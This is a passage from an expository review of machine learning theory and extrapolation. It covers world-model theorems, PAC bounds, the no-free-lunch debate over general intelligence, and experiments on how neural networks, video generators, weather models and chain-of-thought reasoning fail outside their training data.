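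They illustrated this with a corridor leading to a fork, where the agent must take the upper or lower branch. In half of the runs, the "up" and "down" controls are swapped. An agent without memory reached the correct end only 19% of the time, worse than the 50% expected from guessing, because training pulled it in opposite directions. Agents with memory succeeded in 75% to 88% of runs. When these agents first arrived at the fork, the researchers could not tell from their internal states whether the controls were swapped. After the agents had tried a branch and come back, the researchers could tell with at least 97% accuracy. Having this information did not guarantee success, however. One agent with memory was told directly whether the controls were swapped and still succeeded only 78% of the time, while a simpler agent without memory succeeded every time when told.

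### Models in pieces

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, question whether real agents could ever meet the standard of the 2025 theorem. They consider agents that act only on their present state and goal, without randomising. If such an agent is imperfect, then for any failure rate below 1, there are sufficiently deep goals on which it does worse, because small shortfalls can multiply over a long series of sub-goals. This is consistent with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which applies to any fixed depth, but it means that one can't keep making the guaranteed model more accurate by assuming the same failure rate for ever deeper goals.

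Lu and colleagues instead check one transition at a time. They certify a transition if the agent's choices fit its true probability closely enough, and prove a limit on the error in the estimate. In a maze with 625 positions, they placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and some paper at uncertified ones. The agent took nearly the best route to the key and then the door, but often went in circles when looking for the pen and paper. An agent can therefore be very good at some long tasks even if its model is badly wrong elsewhere.

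The check requires the true probability of each transition, or a good estimate of it, so the certified transitions are accurate partly by construction. It can help someone decide where to trust an agent in a world they already know, but it can't extract knowledge that nobody else has, which is one of the uses Richens and colleagues hope for. Lu and colleagues make no claims about transitions that fail the check, because the agent might model them well but plan badly.

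### An agent smaller than its world

An agent is always smaller than the world that contains it. Suppose it takes B bits to describe the state of the world, including the agent, and M of these bits are the agent's memory. The memory has 2^M states and the world has 2^B, so each memory state must stand for 2^(B−M) world states on average. If the memory is 100 bits smaller than the world, that is about 10^30 world states. An agent therefore can't have a separate memory state for every state its world could be in, no matter how much data it sees. More storage would not remove Wolpert's limits on what a predictor can infer about a world that contains it.

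This argument applies to the state of the world but not necessarily to its laws. A building with 40 independent light switches has 2^40 states, or about a trillion, and a table of the transition probabilities between them would be enormous. The rule that each switch controls its own light fits in one sentence and determines the whole table. The 2025 theorem requires only that the agent's choices determine the transition probabilities, so a short rule would be enough. Regularity can also reduce the memory needed to record the state, since a million lights that are always either all on or all off take only one bit.

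In an irregular world, however, storage also limits how capable an agent can be. A world might have a million states and two actions, with each action in each state succeeding with a probability of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, unrelated to the others. Specifying one of five values takes about 2.3 bits, so all two million probabilities take about 4.6 million bits. By the theorem, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 on every goal of depth up to 57 would encode each probability with an error below 0.1, which is enough to tell the five values apart. An agent whose program and memory together take up a million bits can't store that much information, so it must exceed that failure rate on at least one of those goals. It could still do well at goals that involve only a small part of the world.

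Lu and colleagues base their own case for partial models on the limits of exploration instead of storage. They argue that a large world has far more possible long-term goals than any agent could explore in a realistic amount of time, so an agent's abilities are bound to be uneven. On either argument, an agent can be general enough to handle a wide range of tasks, but not every task that one could define.

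### Where the competence comes from

The theorem of Richens and colleagues assumes that an agent is competent and works out what it must then contain. It doesn't settle whether learning from finite data can produce such an agent, because it has implications in both directions. The researchers suggest that training on many different goals could force an agent to learn a world model, which would then help it with goals it had never met. They also point out that if a general agent must contain an accurate model, training the agent is at least as hard as learning that model, which may not be feasible for many real systems.

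Their experiment had 20 states and 5 actions, so 10,000 random steps gave about 100 tries of each combination of state and action, and the recovered probabilities were still wrong by 0.031 on average. In most real environments, an agent will never try most of the available actions even once. Lu and colleagues had to choose an assumption about untried actions for their agents, and treated every possible next state as equally likely. The agents' experience would have fitted any other assumption equally well.

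## Learning guarantees and the no-free-lunch theorems

An agent that has never tried an action has to guess what the action would do, and its other experience can't make the guess certain. Learning theorists therefore settle for rules that are "probably approximately correct". This standard grew out of *A Theory of the Learnable*, in which Valiant (1984) asked which rules a learner can acquire in a feasible number of steps. A rule is approximately correct if its error, the probability that it gets a new case wrong, is low. "Probably" means that the learner finds such a rule for nearly all the sets of training data it might receive.

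### How many examples are enough

Suppose that a hypothesis class contains |H| rules, that one of them is exactly right, and that the training examples are independent draws from one distribution. The learner returns any rule that fits them all. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, this rule has an error of at most ε if the number of examples is at least

(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

The proof takes three steps:

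1. A rule with an error above ε is right on a random example with a probability below 1 − ε. It is right on all m examples with a probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm).
2. There are at most |H| such rules, so the probability that any of them fits all the examples is below |H| · e^(−εm).
3. Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

For 2^100 rules, an error of 1% and a failure probability of 5%, the formula gives (69.3 + 3.0) / 0.01, or about 7,230 examples. Squaring the number of rules, to 2^200, raises this only to about 14,160. With 2^100 rules, cutting the failure probability from 5% to one in a million raises the number of examples to about 8,310.

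The formula counts examples but not computing time. Trying 2^100 rules at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. Valiant showed that some useful classes of logical rules need no such search. In a simple case, each input has 50 yes-or-no features. The true rule requires some features to be present and others to be absent, and the rest don't matter. There are 3^50 such rules, or about 7 × 10^23. The learner starts with all 100 possible requirements and deletes every one that a positive example fails to meet. The remaining requirements form a rule that fits all the data, and about 5,790 examples are enough for the same guarantee.

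The first step of the proof assumes that new cases come from the training distribution. A rule with an error above 1% will probably fail on at least one training example, but only because it is as likely to fail on each of them as on a new case. An app that has learned to recognise poisonous mushrooms from photographs taken in Norway might be wrong about every species that grows only in Japan, and no number of Norwegian photographs would reveal this. If the new distribution makes each case at most five times as likely as before, the error can rise at most fivefold, from 1% to 5%. The guarantee sets no limit on the error for cases that had no chance of appearing in the training data. A learner can still be right about those cases, but only if its hypothesis class or bias happens to favour a rule that is correct for them.

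### A learning problem that the axioms leave open

The formula doesn't help with infinite classes, such as all rules of the form "yes if x is greater than t". For yes-or-no rules, theorists instead use the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a class can label in every possible way. The threshold rules have a VC dimension of 1, because they can't label a smaller number "yes" and a larger one "no". A class has a guarantee of this kind for all distributions exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

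Ben-David and colleagues (2019), in *Learnability can be undecidable*, found a different kind of learning problem for which no such test exists. An unknown distribution gives all its probability to finitely many numbers between 0 and 1. From a sample, the learner must return a finite set of numbers that contains nearly all the probability. Some learner can do this if and only if finitely many sizes of infinity (possibly none) lie between that of the whole numbers and that of the real numbers. The standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor disprove that condition.

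This result has almost no bearing on real machines, because a "learner" here is any mathematical function from samples to sets, even one that no program can compute, and the problem requires exact real numbers. If the distribution covers positive whole numbers instead, the learner can return every number up to the largest it has seen, and 300 examples are enough to capture 99% of the probability in 95% of cases. A computer that stores numbers in 64 bits could return all the numbers it can represent. The result does show that no test like the VC dimension can cover every kind of learning problem.

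### Every learner gets half right

If the hypothesis class includes every possible rule, the guarantee becomes useless. There are about a million 20-bit inputs and 2^1,048,576 ways to label them "yes" or "no", so the formula gives a sample size of about 73 million examples, many times the number of different inputs.

*The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) proves one of the "no-free-lunch" theorems. If we count only errors on inputs that the learner hasn't seen, and average them over all possible rules with equal weight for each, no learner has an advantage over any other.

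For example, three bits can form eight inputs. Suppose a learner has seen five of them: 000, 001 and 010 have the label 0, and 011 and 101 have the label 1. A learner that predicts whichever bit is in the majority gives 0, 1 and 1 for the remaining inputs, 100, 110 and 111. A contrary learner predicts the opposite, 1, 0 and 0.

| True labels of 100, 110 and 111 | Majority learner gets right | Contrary learner gets right |
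|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |

If all eight completions are equally likely, both learners average 1.5 right out of three. So does every other learner, because whatever it predicts, one completion agrees with all three predictions, three agree with two, three agree with one, and one agrees with none. In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) explain that this happens in general because, when all rules are equally likely, each unseen input is equally likely to have each label, whatever labels the learner has already seen.

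The theorem also applies to methods for choosing a learner. In cross-validation, a developer sets aside some of the training data, tests several learners on it and chooses the one that does best. "Anti-cross-validation" chooses the one that does worst, yet it performs just as well on Wolpert's average.

This is consistent with the guarantee for finite classes, which assumes that some rule in the class is right, because that assumption is hardly ever true under Wolpert's average. If 7,230 different inputs have random labels, the probability that any of 2^100 rules fits them all is at most 2^−7130. Even if one did, the fit would be a coincidence, and the rule's expected error on unseen cases would still be one half. Wolpert therefore concluded that a good fit, a small VC dimension and a large training set do not together make a low error on unseen inputs probable. But someone who initially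 thought there was even a one-in-a-billion chance that one of the rules was right would be practically certain of it after seeing such a fit.

### The case against general intelligence

In December 2025 the computer scientist Yann LeCun said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He and his co-authors use the no-free-lunch theorems to make this case in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that no single learner can be the best at every problem, so a definition of general intelligence that covers everything computable sets an impossible goal. A definition that covers less describes a specialist, however versatile, and they consider it a contradiction to call that "general". They think people seem general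 to themselves only because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, for instance, is good at chess by human standards but poor by a computer's. They add that a system with finite energy would have almost none for each task if it had to divide it among infinitely many.

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) uses the no-free-lunch theorems to argue that a claim of generality is undefined, rather than false, if it doesn't state a distribution of tasks. He also proves that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can make a system fail his definition of AGI. But that definition depends on thresholds, so a system can fail it after only a small drop in performance. If scores run from 0 to 1, moving 1% of the probability to other tasks changes the average score by at most 0.01.

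Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder quotes Hassabis as accepting that any finite system must specialise to some degree. He said that a general system can in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains and large AI models are approximately such systems. This goes too far as a claim about learning because, by Putnam's argument, no single program can learn to predict every computable sequence, even with unlimited resources, although a computer can run any program.

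Goldfeder and colleagues answer Hassabis differently, arguing that people with finite time and memory can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. The same is true of any physical object, since an arbitrary yes-or-no rule for 100-bit inputs takes about 10^30 bits to store. Nearly all these rules are lists of random labels that nobody would want to learn.

### What the average leaves out

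If the theorem ruled out general intelligence, it would rule out human learning too. A doctor, a chess program and a tossed coin all average 50% on yes-or-no problems when every possible problem counts equally. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that people aren't general, but on this average specialists have no advantage either. If proteins were equally likely to fold in every conceivable way, a program built to predict their structures would do no better than one built for a different task. The case for specialists must therefore rest on other evidence. The paper cites AlphaFold, which became very accurate by concentrating on protein structures, and research in which training one network on several tasks made it worse at some of them. This evidence is about getting the best performance on a given task, but a system could be competent at many tasks without being the best at any. The argument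 from finite energy also assumes that tasks have little in common, yet a person who has learned to read can use that skill in each new subject without learning it again.

Goldfeder and colleagues would replace general intelligence with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". Such a system could learn to outdo people at anything they can do, and could also learn useful tasks that they can't do. Much of this disagreement is about the word "general", because the system would count as generally intelligent in the sense used here, which requires a wide range of tasks but not all of them.

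A larger objection to the no-free-lunch theorems is that almost all the problems they average over are random. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, give a formula for how rare patterns are. Of all possible lists of labels of a given length, fewer than one in 10^29 has a description at least 100 bits shorter than the list. Giving every list the same weight is a strong assumption, equivalent to being certain that past cases carry no information about new ones. After a million 1s in a row, a learner with this assumption would still assign a probability of one half to the next label being 0.

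Wolpert knew that his average was open to this objection, and said he was not claiming that all learners do equally well in practice. But he also defended the average, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) recount in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*. He argued that there are many alternatives to equal weights, and that as many of them would favour one learner as would favour its rival. Users of a particular learner therefore had to show that the world suited it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this argument raises the same problem again, because it gives equal weight to all the ways of weighting problems. They hold that Wolpert has to justify his assumption, and that nobody needs to assume objective probabilities for learning problems.

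The theorem still holds for some unequal weights, because they are symmetrical enough. Lattimore and Hutter show that it fails for Solomonoff's weights, which favour rules with short programs. Under these weights, if the total number of inputs is large enough, some learner that has seen all but a fixed number of them gets more than half of the rest right on average. The proof uses only one simple rule, "the label is always 1". This rule keeps at least a fixed share of the weight however many inputs there are, so a learner gains by predicting 1 whenever every label so far has been 1. The advantage may be tiny, and Lattimore and Hutter call the result "extremely weak". They also describe a method that does well on all problems with enough structure, given suitable training data, but a computer can only approximate it, and there is no way to compute how close the approximation is.

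### Do networks and data favour simple rules?

A preference for simplicity is useful only if real problems tend to be simple and practical learners have that preference. Goldblum and colleagues tested both conditions. They trained networks on several tabular datasets and two sets of small photographs, then measured how many bits it would take to store the compressed network together with the corrections needed to recover every label. On most of the tabular datasets and both sets of photographs, this took far fewer bits than a plain list of the labels, which would almost never happen if the labels were random.

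They then gave tabular data to networks designed for images. They turned each row of a table, such as the details of a flight that might be delayed, into a picture with one pixel per column. These networks look for patterns among neighbouring pixels, which meant nothing in such pictures, yet they still predicted well. The researchers explain most of this success with a version of the finite-class guarantee that replaces |H| by a penalty for complexity. With a rule that takes K bits to describe and n examples, the error on new cases exceeds the error on the training data by at most

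√( (K · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

For a rule of 1,000 bits, 100,000 examples and a failure probability of 5%, the difference is at most about 6 percentage points. For a rule of a million bits, the formula gives a limit above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. The formula holds even if no rule in the class is exactly right, but it requires new cases to come from the training distribution.

Language models also favoured simple sequences. Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from short formulas that used addition, multiplication and whole-number division. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 for i = 0, 1, 2, 3. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, assigned exponentially lower probabilities to sequences whose shortest formulas were longer. Its largest version, with 175 billion parameters, assigned higher probabilities to simple sequences than much smaller versions did.

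GPT-3 could have learned this preference from its training text, so the researchers also tested an untrained version of GPT-2, an earlier model, with random parameters. It generated binary sequences of length 10, and they measured each sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest block that generates it by repetition. The untrained model produced simple sequences exponentially more often than complex ones, and training strengthened this preference.

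Goldblum and colleagues argue that the knowledge the theorems require need not come from a developer selecting a learner for each new dataset, because cross-validation can make the choice automatically. They imagine choosing the best of 100 million models by testing them all on 20,000 examples. They say that, with a probability above 99%, the chosen model's error on new cases would be less than 3.4 percentage points higher than on those examples. Their formula gives a tighter limit of about 2.4 points.

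The experiments make it hard to believe that each kind of data needs its own kind of learner. But researchers collected these datasets because they expected to find something in them, so the datasets probably overstate how simple the world is. A preference for repetition or short formulas is also much narrower than Solomonoff's preference for short programs. Goldblum and colleagues themselves point out that a transformer does a limited amount of computation for each input, which prevents it from carrying out many simple algorithms. Because the tests drew new cases from the same sources as the training data, they don't show that a preference for simplicity is enough for extrapolation.

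### Justified relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend learning without claiming that the world is simple. They note that the theorems concern "data-only" learners, which go from data to a rule with no other input. Many standard methods also need a model, meaning a hypothesis class that somebody chooses for the problem. One such method returns the rule in the class with the fewest errors on the training data. For a class of 2^100 rules, about 1.46 million examples guarantee, with 95% probability, that this rule's error is within one percentage point of the best in the class, even if no rule in the class is exactly right. Choosing the rule with the most errors has no such guarantee. The first method is therefore better for any given class, but the reasons for choosing the class must come from what we know about the problem.

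Sterkenburg and Grünwald's view explains how learning theory and the no-free-lunch theorems can both be correct. It helps less with an agent that faces unfamiliar tasks, because nobody will be there to choose a hypothesis class for each one. If the agent chooses its own class from its data, the agent as a whole is again a data-only learner, and a weaker no-free-lunch theorem, which doesn't depend on averages, applies to it. For every data-only learner, there is some situation in which it does badly and another learner does well. In a textbook version that they cite, the learner sees at most half of the possible inputs, and in some situation its expected error is at least 25% while another learner makes no errors.

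Every learner therefore needs assumptions, and a general agent must fail in some worlds where a different agent would succeed, but those worlds need not include the actual one. Whether the actual world suits a particular learner is an empirical question, and Hume's problem affects the answer no more than it affects any other scientific finding. Developers can easily investigate part of this question by testing a network on cases from places or times that its training data did not cover.

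## Neural networks outside their training data, since 1998

In 1998, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published an experiment with a neural network that could copy even numbers but not odd ones. *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) describes a version with four-digit binary numbers. The training inputs include 0010, 1000, 1010 and 0100. After training, the network typically copies 1110 and 0110 correctly, though it has never seen them, but it turns 1111 into 1110 and 0011 into 0010. All the training numbers ended in 0, and the network ends every answer in 0 too.

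The cause is how training adjusts the parameters. The network has a separate output unit for each of the four digits, so the last unit couldn't use what the other three learned about copying. The right answer for the last unit was 0 in every example, so it learned to produce 0 whatever the input. The connections from the last input digit didn't change at all, because training changes a connection in proportion to the value it carries, and this value was always 0.

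Two rules fit these data perfectly: copy all four digits, or copy the first three and write a 0. People choose the first rule because they treat the digits alike. Marcus took the network's failure as evidence that networks need help from a system that handles explicit rules and variables. But a designer can also build the missing bias into a network by using the same parameters for every digit, which forces it to treat the last digit like the others. Convolutional networks, common in image recognition, similarly apply the same parameters at every position in a picture. The failure therefore comes from combining the original network's design with these data, and other networks need not share it.

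### What universal approximation covers

Marcus's network failed even though suitable parameters for copying exist. In 1989 George Cybenko, Kurt Hornik and others proved versions of what is now called the universal approximation theorem. Take any continuous function f, any closed and bounded region of inputs, and any tolerance ε above zero. Some network g with a single inner layer then satisfies

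|g(x) − f(x)| < ε for every x in the region.

The theorem puts no limit on the error outside the region. Suppose a network g fits f between −1 and 1, and we add a unit that computes c · max(0, x − 1). The unit outputs zero up to x = 1, so the fit doesn't change. At x = 2 it changes the output by c, which can be any number. So for any value at x = 2, there is a network that outputs that value and fits f equally well between −1 and 1. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will find any of these networks.

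### Straight lines beyond the data

*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studied ReLU networks, which use the function max(0, z). The output of such a network consists of finitely many flat pieces, so it must eventually follow a straight line, and the paper showed that in trained networks this happens close to the data. It proved that along any straight line leading away from the origin, the slope of the output approaches a constant, and at distance t it differs from that constant by an amount proportional to 1/t. The proof covers networks with one inner layer, in an idealised limit of infinite width and infinitely small training steps. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, a straight line always accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the predictions outside the training range.

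Suppose a network fits x² perfectly between −1 and 1, then continues beyond x = 1 with the slope it has reached there, which is 2.

| x | x² | Network's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 10 | 100 | 19 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 199 |

More examples between −1 and 1 would improve the fit there, but the line would stay straight outside that range. In the experiments, such networks also failed to extrapolate cosines and square roots.

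Neural networks can extrapolate linear functions if the training data cover every direction. In an idealised setting, a network learns a linear function of d variables exactly, for all inputs, from 2d examples, a positive and a negative one along each of d perpendicular directions. When Xu and colleagues held one variable constant or kept some variables positive, the networks extrapolated badly. This fits Marcus's result, since copying is a linear function and his training data never varied the last digit.

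A designer can choose other units to suit the task. Networks with cosine units can extrapolate cosines. A network with one inner layer of squaring units extrapolates x², but a deeper one does not, because repeated squaring produces higher powers. Building in suitable operations also helps with harder tasks, such as finding the shortest route through a road network. One method repeatedly updates each town's distance from the start to the smallest value of "a neighbour's distance plus the length of the road between them". If the designer builds "take the smallest" into the network, training only has to find the addition, which is linear. Xu and colleagues found that networks with suitable steps of this kind could handle larger graphs and unfamiliar road lengths. They acknowledge that someone has to know which steps to build in, or search through many designs.

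### Nearly every new case is outside the hull

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) showed that the new inputs successful networks handle hardly ever fall inside the convex hull of their training data. This rules out an explanation some researchers had hoped would account for failures like these, that networks succeed inside the hull and fail outside it.

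A new case lies outside the hull if some weighted sum of its coordinates is higher than for any training case. With more dimensions there are more such sums, so more ways to be extreme. If N points are spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, then for large d a new point almost certainly falls inside their hull when N is above

2^(d/2) / d,

and almost certainly outside when N is below it. For d = 100 this is about 11 trillion points. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already made a similar point, noting that most of the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies near its boundary. In a ball with 100 dimensions, 99.4% of it is in the outermost 5% of the radius.

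Balestriero and colleagues tested whether a trained network rearranges its inputs so that new cases fall inside the hull of the training set. They used a network trained on a million photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection. The network represents each picture as 512 numbers. When they looked at only 10 of these numbers, 90% of new photographs fell inside the hull. With 20 numbers it was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%.

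Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that the relevant space has fewer dimensions. He used a second network to compress the activity in a classifier's last inner layer into a few numbers. In the compressed space, most new cases lay inside the hull, and better classifiers needed fewer numbers. But compression can mislead. When Balestriero and colleagues used eight popular methods to draw the corners of a many-dimensional cube on a flat page, some corners appeared to lie between others, which no corner of a cube does. In any case, Bonnasse-Gahot agrees that being inside the hull doesn't seem to be what matters.

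Marcus's network shows that being outside the convex hull of the training data doesn't determine whether a network gets an input wrong. A four-digit binary number is a corner of a four-dimensional cube, so every number the network hasn't seen is outside the hull. By this definition the network extrapolates on both 1110 and 1111, but it gets only 1110 right. The two cases differ in whether the training data showed how to treat the digit that changed.

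### Balls that move too fast

Later studies kept Marcus's method of controlling exactly what a network is trained on, but used much larger networks. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (2024), Kang, Yue and colleagues trained video generators on videos of simulated balls that moved at a constant speed, collided or fell. Each network was given the first three frames of a video, enough to work out the balls' speeds, and had to generate the rest. The networks had between 22 million and 310 million parameters and were trained on 30,000 to 3 million videos.

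For balls moving at a constant speed, the largest of these networks had an average speed error of 0.012 on new videos from the training distribution. The measuring method produced an error of 0.010 even on perfect videos. When the balls' sizes or speeds were outside the training range, the error was 0.427. More data didn't reliably reduce this error. A medium-sized network had an error of 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million. A network of 456 million parameters did no better.

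The mistakes suggest that the networks imitated similar training videos. After training on fast balls moving in both directions, a network might make a slow ball reverse direction after the first few frames. A network trained only on red balls and blue squares could turn a red square into a ball. Kang and colleagues concluded from such tests that the networks matched new cases to old ones by colour first, then size, then speed, then shape.

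Networks did better on unfamiliar combinations of familiar objects. Each of these videos contained four of eight kinds of object, such as jars, bars and balls, giving 70 possible combinations. The researchers kept 10 combinations for testing. After training on 6 of the other 60, which together included every pair of objects, a network produced physically implausible videos in 67% of tests. After training on all 60, this fell to 10%. The second training set also had ten times as many videos, so some of the improvement may be due to the number of videos rather than the variety of combinations.

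These networks are small by the standards of commercial video generators, and they were trained only on simple shapes. A person who predicts that a fast ball will keep going has watched thousands of things move at many speeds, but a network trained only on a narrow range of speeds has no evidence that the range is accidental. The experiment therefore shows that larger networks and more examples don't make up for narrow data, at least up to 456 million parameters. It did not test what a large network would learn from varied data.

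Video models have improved much since then. According to *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025), Google's Veo 3 can show a basketball bouncing down a staircase in a way that respects gravity and conserves momentum. *PhysRVG* (2026) describes a model trained with rewards for physically correct motion. Its training videos included only simple pendulums, such as a clock's or a single swinging ball, but sample videos show it generalising to other setups. However, *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?* (September 2026) reports that even the best models frequently break physical laws. The survey *World Models* (2026) concludes that video models have learned regularities that usually accompany physical laws, such as objects falling downwards, without being bound by the laws themselves.

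It is hard to tell whether the improvement comes from better extrapolation, because outsiders rarely know what a commercial model was trained on. One solution is to check whether its videos are consistent with a single law. *Motion Without State* (2026) describes a test in which a ball always starts the same way but rolls along tracks of different shapes. Whatever the shape, the ball's speed should depend only on how far it has dropped, it should never rise above its starting height, and an obstacle should have no effect until the ball touches it. A slow-motion video can still pass. A model that had learned the law would pass on any track, whether or not similar tracks were in its training data.

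### Storms stronger than any in training

Researchers have the complete training data for weather models and can remove part of it. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues did this with FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts global weather, in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. Strong cyclones have very low air pressure at their centre, so the researchers deleted every moment between 1979 and 2015 when pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals. This removed about a quarter of the data and nearly all storms of Category 3 and above. For comparison, they trained other versions on all the data and on a set with a random quarter removed but the strong storms kept. They trained five networks on each set and tested them on the 20 Category 5 storms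 of 2018 to 2023.

The networks trained on strong storms forecast the new ones fairly well, though they tended to underestimate their strength. Removing a random quarter of the training data made little difference. In forecasts from the networks trained without strong storms, each cyclone deepened until its pressure approached 988 hectopascals, the limit of the training data, then almost stopped deepening and barely went below 980. The actual pressure fell below 970 in all the test storms. When a forecast started from a storm stronger than any in training, these networks predicted that it would weaken.

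A forecaster using one of these networks would have had no warning that its forecasts of the strong storms' strength were wrong. It predicted ordinary weather, weaker storms and the paths of the strong storms about as well as the other networks did.

FourCastNet could generalize from strong tropical cyclones in one ocean to those in another, but not from weak cyclones to strong ones. The reduced data still included many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hectopascals, but these didn't help. Such storms draw their energy from temperature differences between air masses, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from the heat released by condensing water, so pressure and wind are related differently. When the researchers removed strong cyclones only from the western Pacific or only from the North Atlantic, the networks did much better. They forecast that every test storm in that region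 would intensify, and for 3 of the 13 Pacific storms the forecasts were about as good as those of networks trained on all the data. Even the networks trained on all the data produced winds near the storm's centre that didn't match the pressure as physical law requires, so their good forecasts of the storm's strength didn't depend on having learned that law.

Sun and colleagues tested one network and one kind of extreme event, because training so many versions is expensive. They expect, but have not shown, that the result applies to other weather models, which learn in a similar way. Forecasters would also never deliberately remove all strong storms from a model's training data. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (October 2026) tested three newer models on 178 tropical cyclones. The two operational models had a larger advantage over a leading physics-based system near cyclones than globally.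 This shows that learned models can be very good at forecasting dangerous weather. But because the researchers did not remove strong storms from these models' training data, it does not show that the models can forecast storms of a strength absent from that data.

### Reasoning in unfamiliar forms

Language models often do better on a problem if they write out intermediate steps before answering, a method called chain-of-thought reasoning. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) tests whether these steps still help when a problem differs from the training data. The researchers couldn't control what data commercial models were trained on, so they built an artificial environment called DataAlchemy and trained language models in it from scratch. They then changed the task, length or format of the problems.

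Suppose a model has learned to apply two operations to a string of letters, such as moving each letter along the alphabet and then reversing the string, and to write down the result of each. A new task would combine familiar operations in an unfamiliar way, a new length would mean longer strings or more steps, and a new format would state the same problem differently. The researchers found that chain-of-thought reasoning was brittle under all three kinds of change, and called it a "mirage" beyond the training distribution. They think models produce steps resembling those they were trained on, whether or not the steps suit the new problem.

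The main objection to the experiment is that its models are tiny next to commercial ones and were trained from scratch on nothing but artificial data. A change that is radical for them, like new wording, may be trivial for a model trained on much of the internet. Evidence from larger models is more mixed. Hua and colleagues' seven-billion-parameter model could follow procedures on inputs several times longer than in training, and language models have since made large gains on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles designed to be unfamiliar. A model that carries out valid steps on familiar problems and fails on others has a narrow skill, like a student who can do long division only in the layout taught at school. The word "mirage" is therefore also misleading, because it suggests that the reasoning was never real. The experiment shows that written steps aren't proof of a general method, but it can't show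 how general the methods of much larger models are.

### When smoothness is enough

Despite the failures so far, extrapolation can be reliable for very smooth functions, as *Into the Danger Zone* (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang, September 2026) proved. The theorem concerns holomorphic functions, which equal a power series near every point, such as 1 + x + x²/2 + … for the exponential function. In principle, the values of such a function on any interval, however short, determine the rest of it.

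Extrapolation is difficult in practice because small errors can grow enormously. The degree-10 Chebyshev polynomial stays between −1 and 1 on the interval from −1 to 1, but equals 262,087 at x = 2. Adding a thousandth of it to a fitted function changes the predictions by at most 0.001 inside the interval, but by 262 at x = 2. A learner must therefore avoid polynomials too complicated for the amount of data it has.

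Adcock and colleagues consider functions of many variables, even infinitely many, and draw m random training examples in which every variable lies between −1 and 1. The learner then has to predict anywhere in a larger box. They prove that, without noise and with high probability, the largest error anywhere in that box is at most proportional to

(m / log⁴ m)^(1 − 1/p).

Here p is between 0 and 1, and is smaller if the variables' influence decreases faster along the list. For p = 1/2, the bound is proportional to (log⁴ m) / m. Enough data can therefore make the error arbitrarily small, even if every test case lies outside the training range. The usual guarantees of learning theory don't cover such cases, because they assume almost nothing about the function.

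The larger box may be only slightly larger than the training box. Suppose p = 1/2 and the functions remain holomorphic out to twice the size of the training box when all variables move outwards together. If the box has to grow equally in every direction, the theorem then covers a box only about 2.7% wider. To cover one 34% wider, the functions would have to remain holomorphic out to 11 times the size of the training box. The box can extend much further for variables with little influence.

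Adcock and colleagues tested ordinary networks on a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing and on the equations of fluid flow. As they added examples, the error outside the training range kept falling, though more slowly than the error inside it.

They acknowledge that the theorem has limits. Many problems aren't this smooth. For instance, when two balls collide, their speeds jump. The theorem's networks are built specially to imitate polynomials, and finding the best one would generally take an impractical amount of computation. The theorem also doesn't cover forecasts further into the future than those in training. Still, it gives a precise condition under which a learner can go beyond its data, and that condition concerns the function being learned as much as the learner.

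### How much broad data can do

Developers can also try to avoid the problem by training a model on data broad enough that few of the cases it is later given lie outside them. A few odd numbers would have been enough to teach Marcus's network to copy the last digit. Marcus wrote in *Deep Learning* (2018) that networks generalise well only if they have a great deal of data and are tested on similar cases. Supporters of broad data can accept this and reply that nearly everything resembles something in a large enough collection.

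There is good evidence for part of this reply. In Smart Cities Dive (2026), Hassanzadeh says that AI weather models can forecast an event that has no precedent in one region if similar events have occurred in another. He and his colleagues reached the same conclusion about the unprecedented rainfall in Dubai in 2024. A global weather record therefore includes precedents for many events that are new to a particular region. Language models have also stopped making many of the mistakes that critics once collected. In 2020 Marcus reported that GPT-2, told that there were six frogs on a log and that two left and three joined, answered seventeen. Current models rarely make such mistakes. This could be because they reason better about unfamiliar problems or because fewer problems are unfamiliar to them, and the answers alone don't show which.

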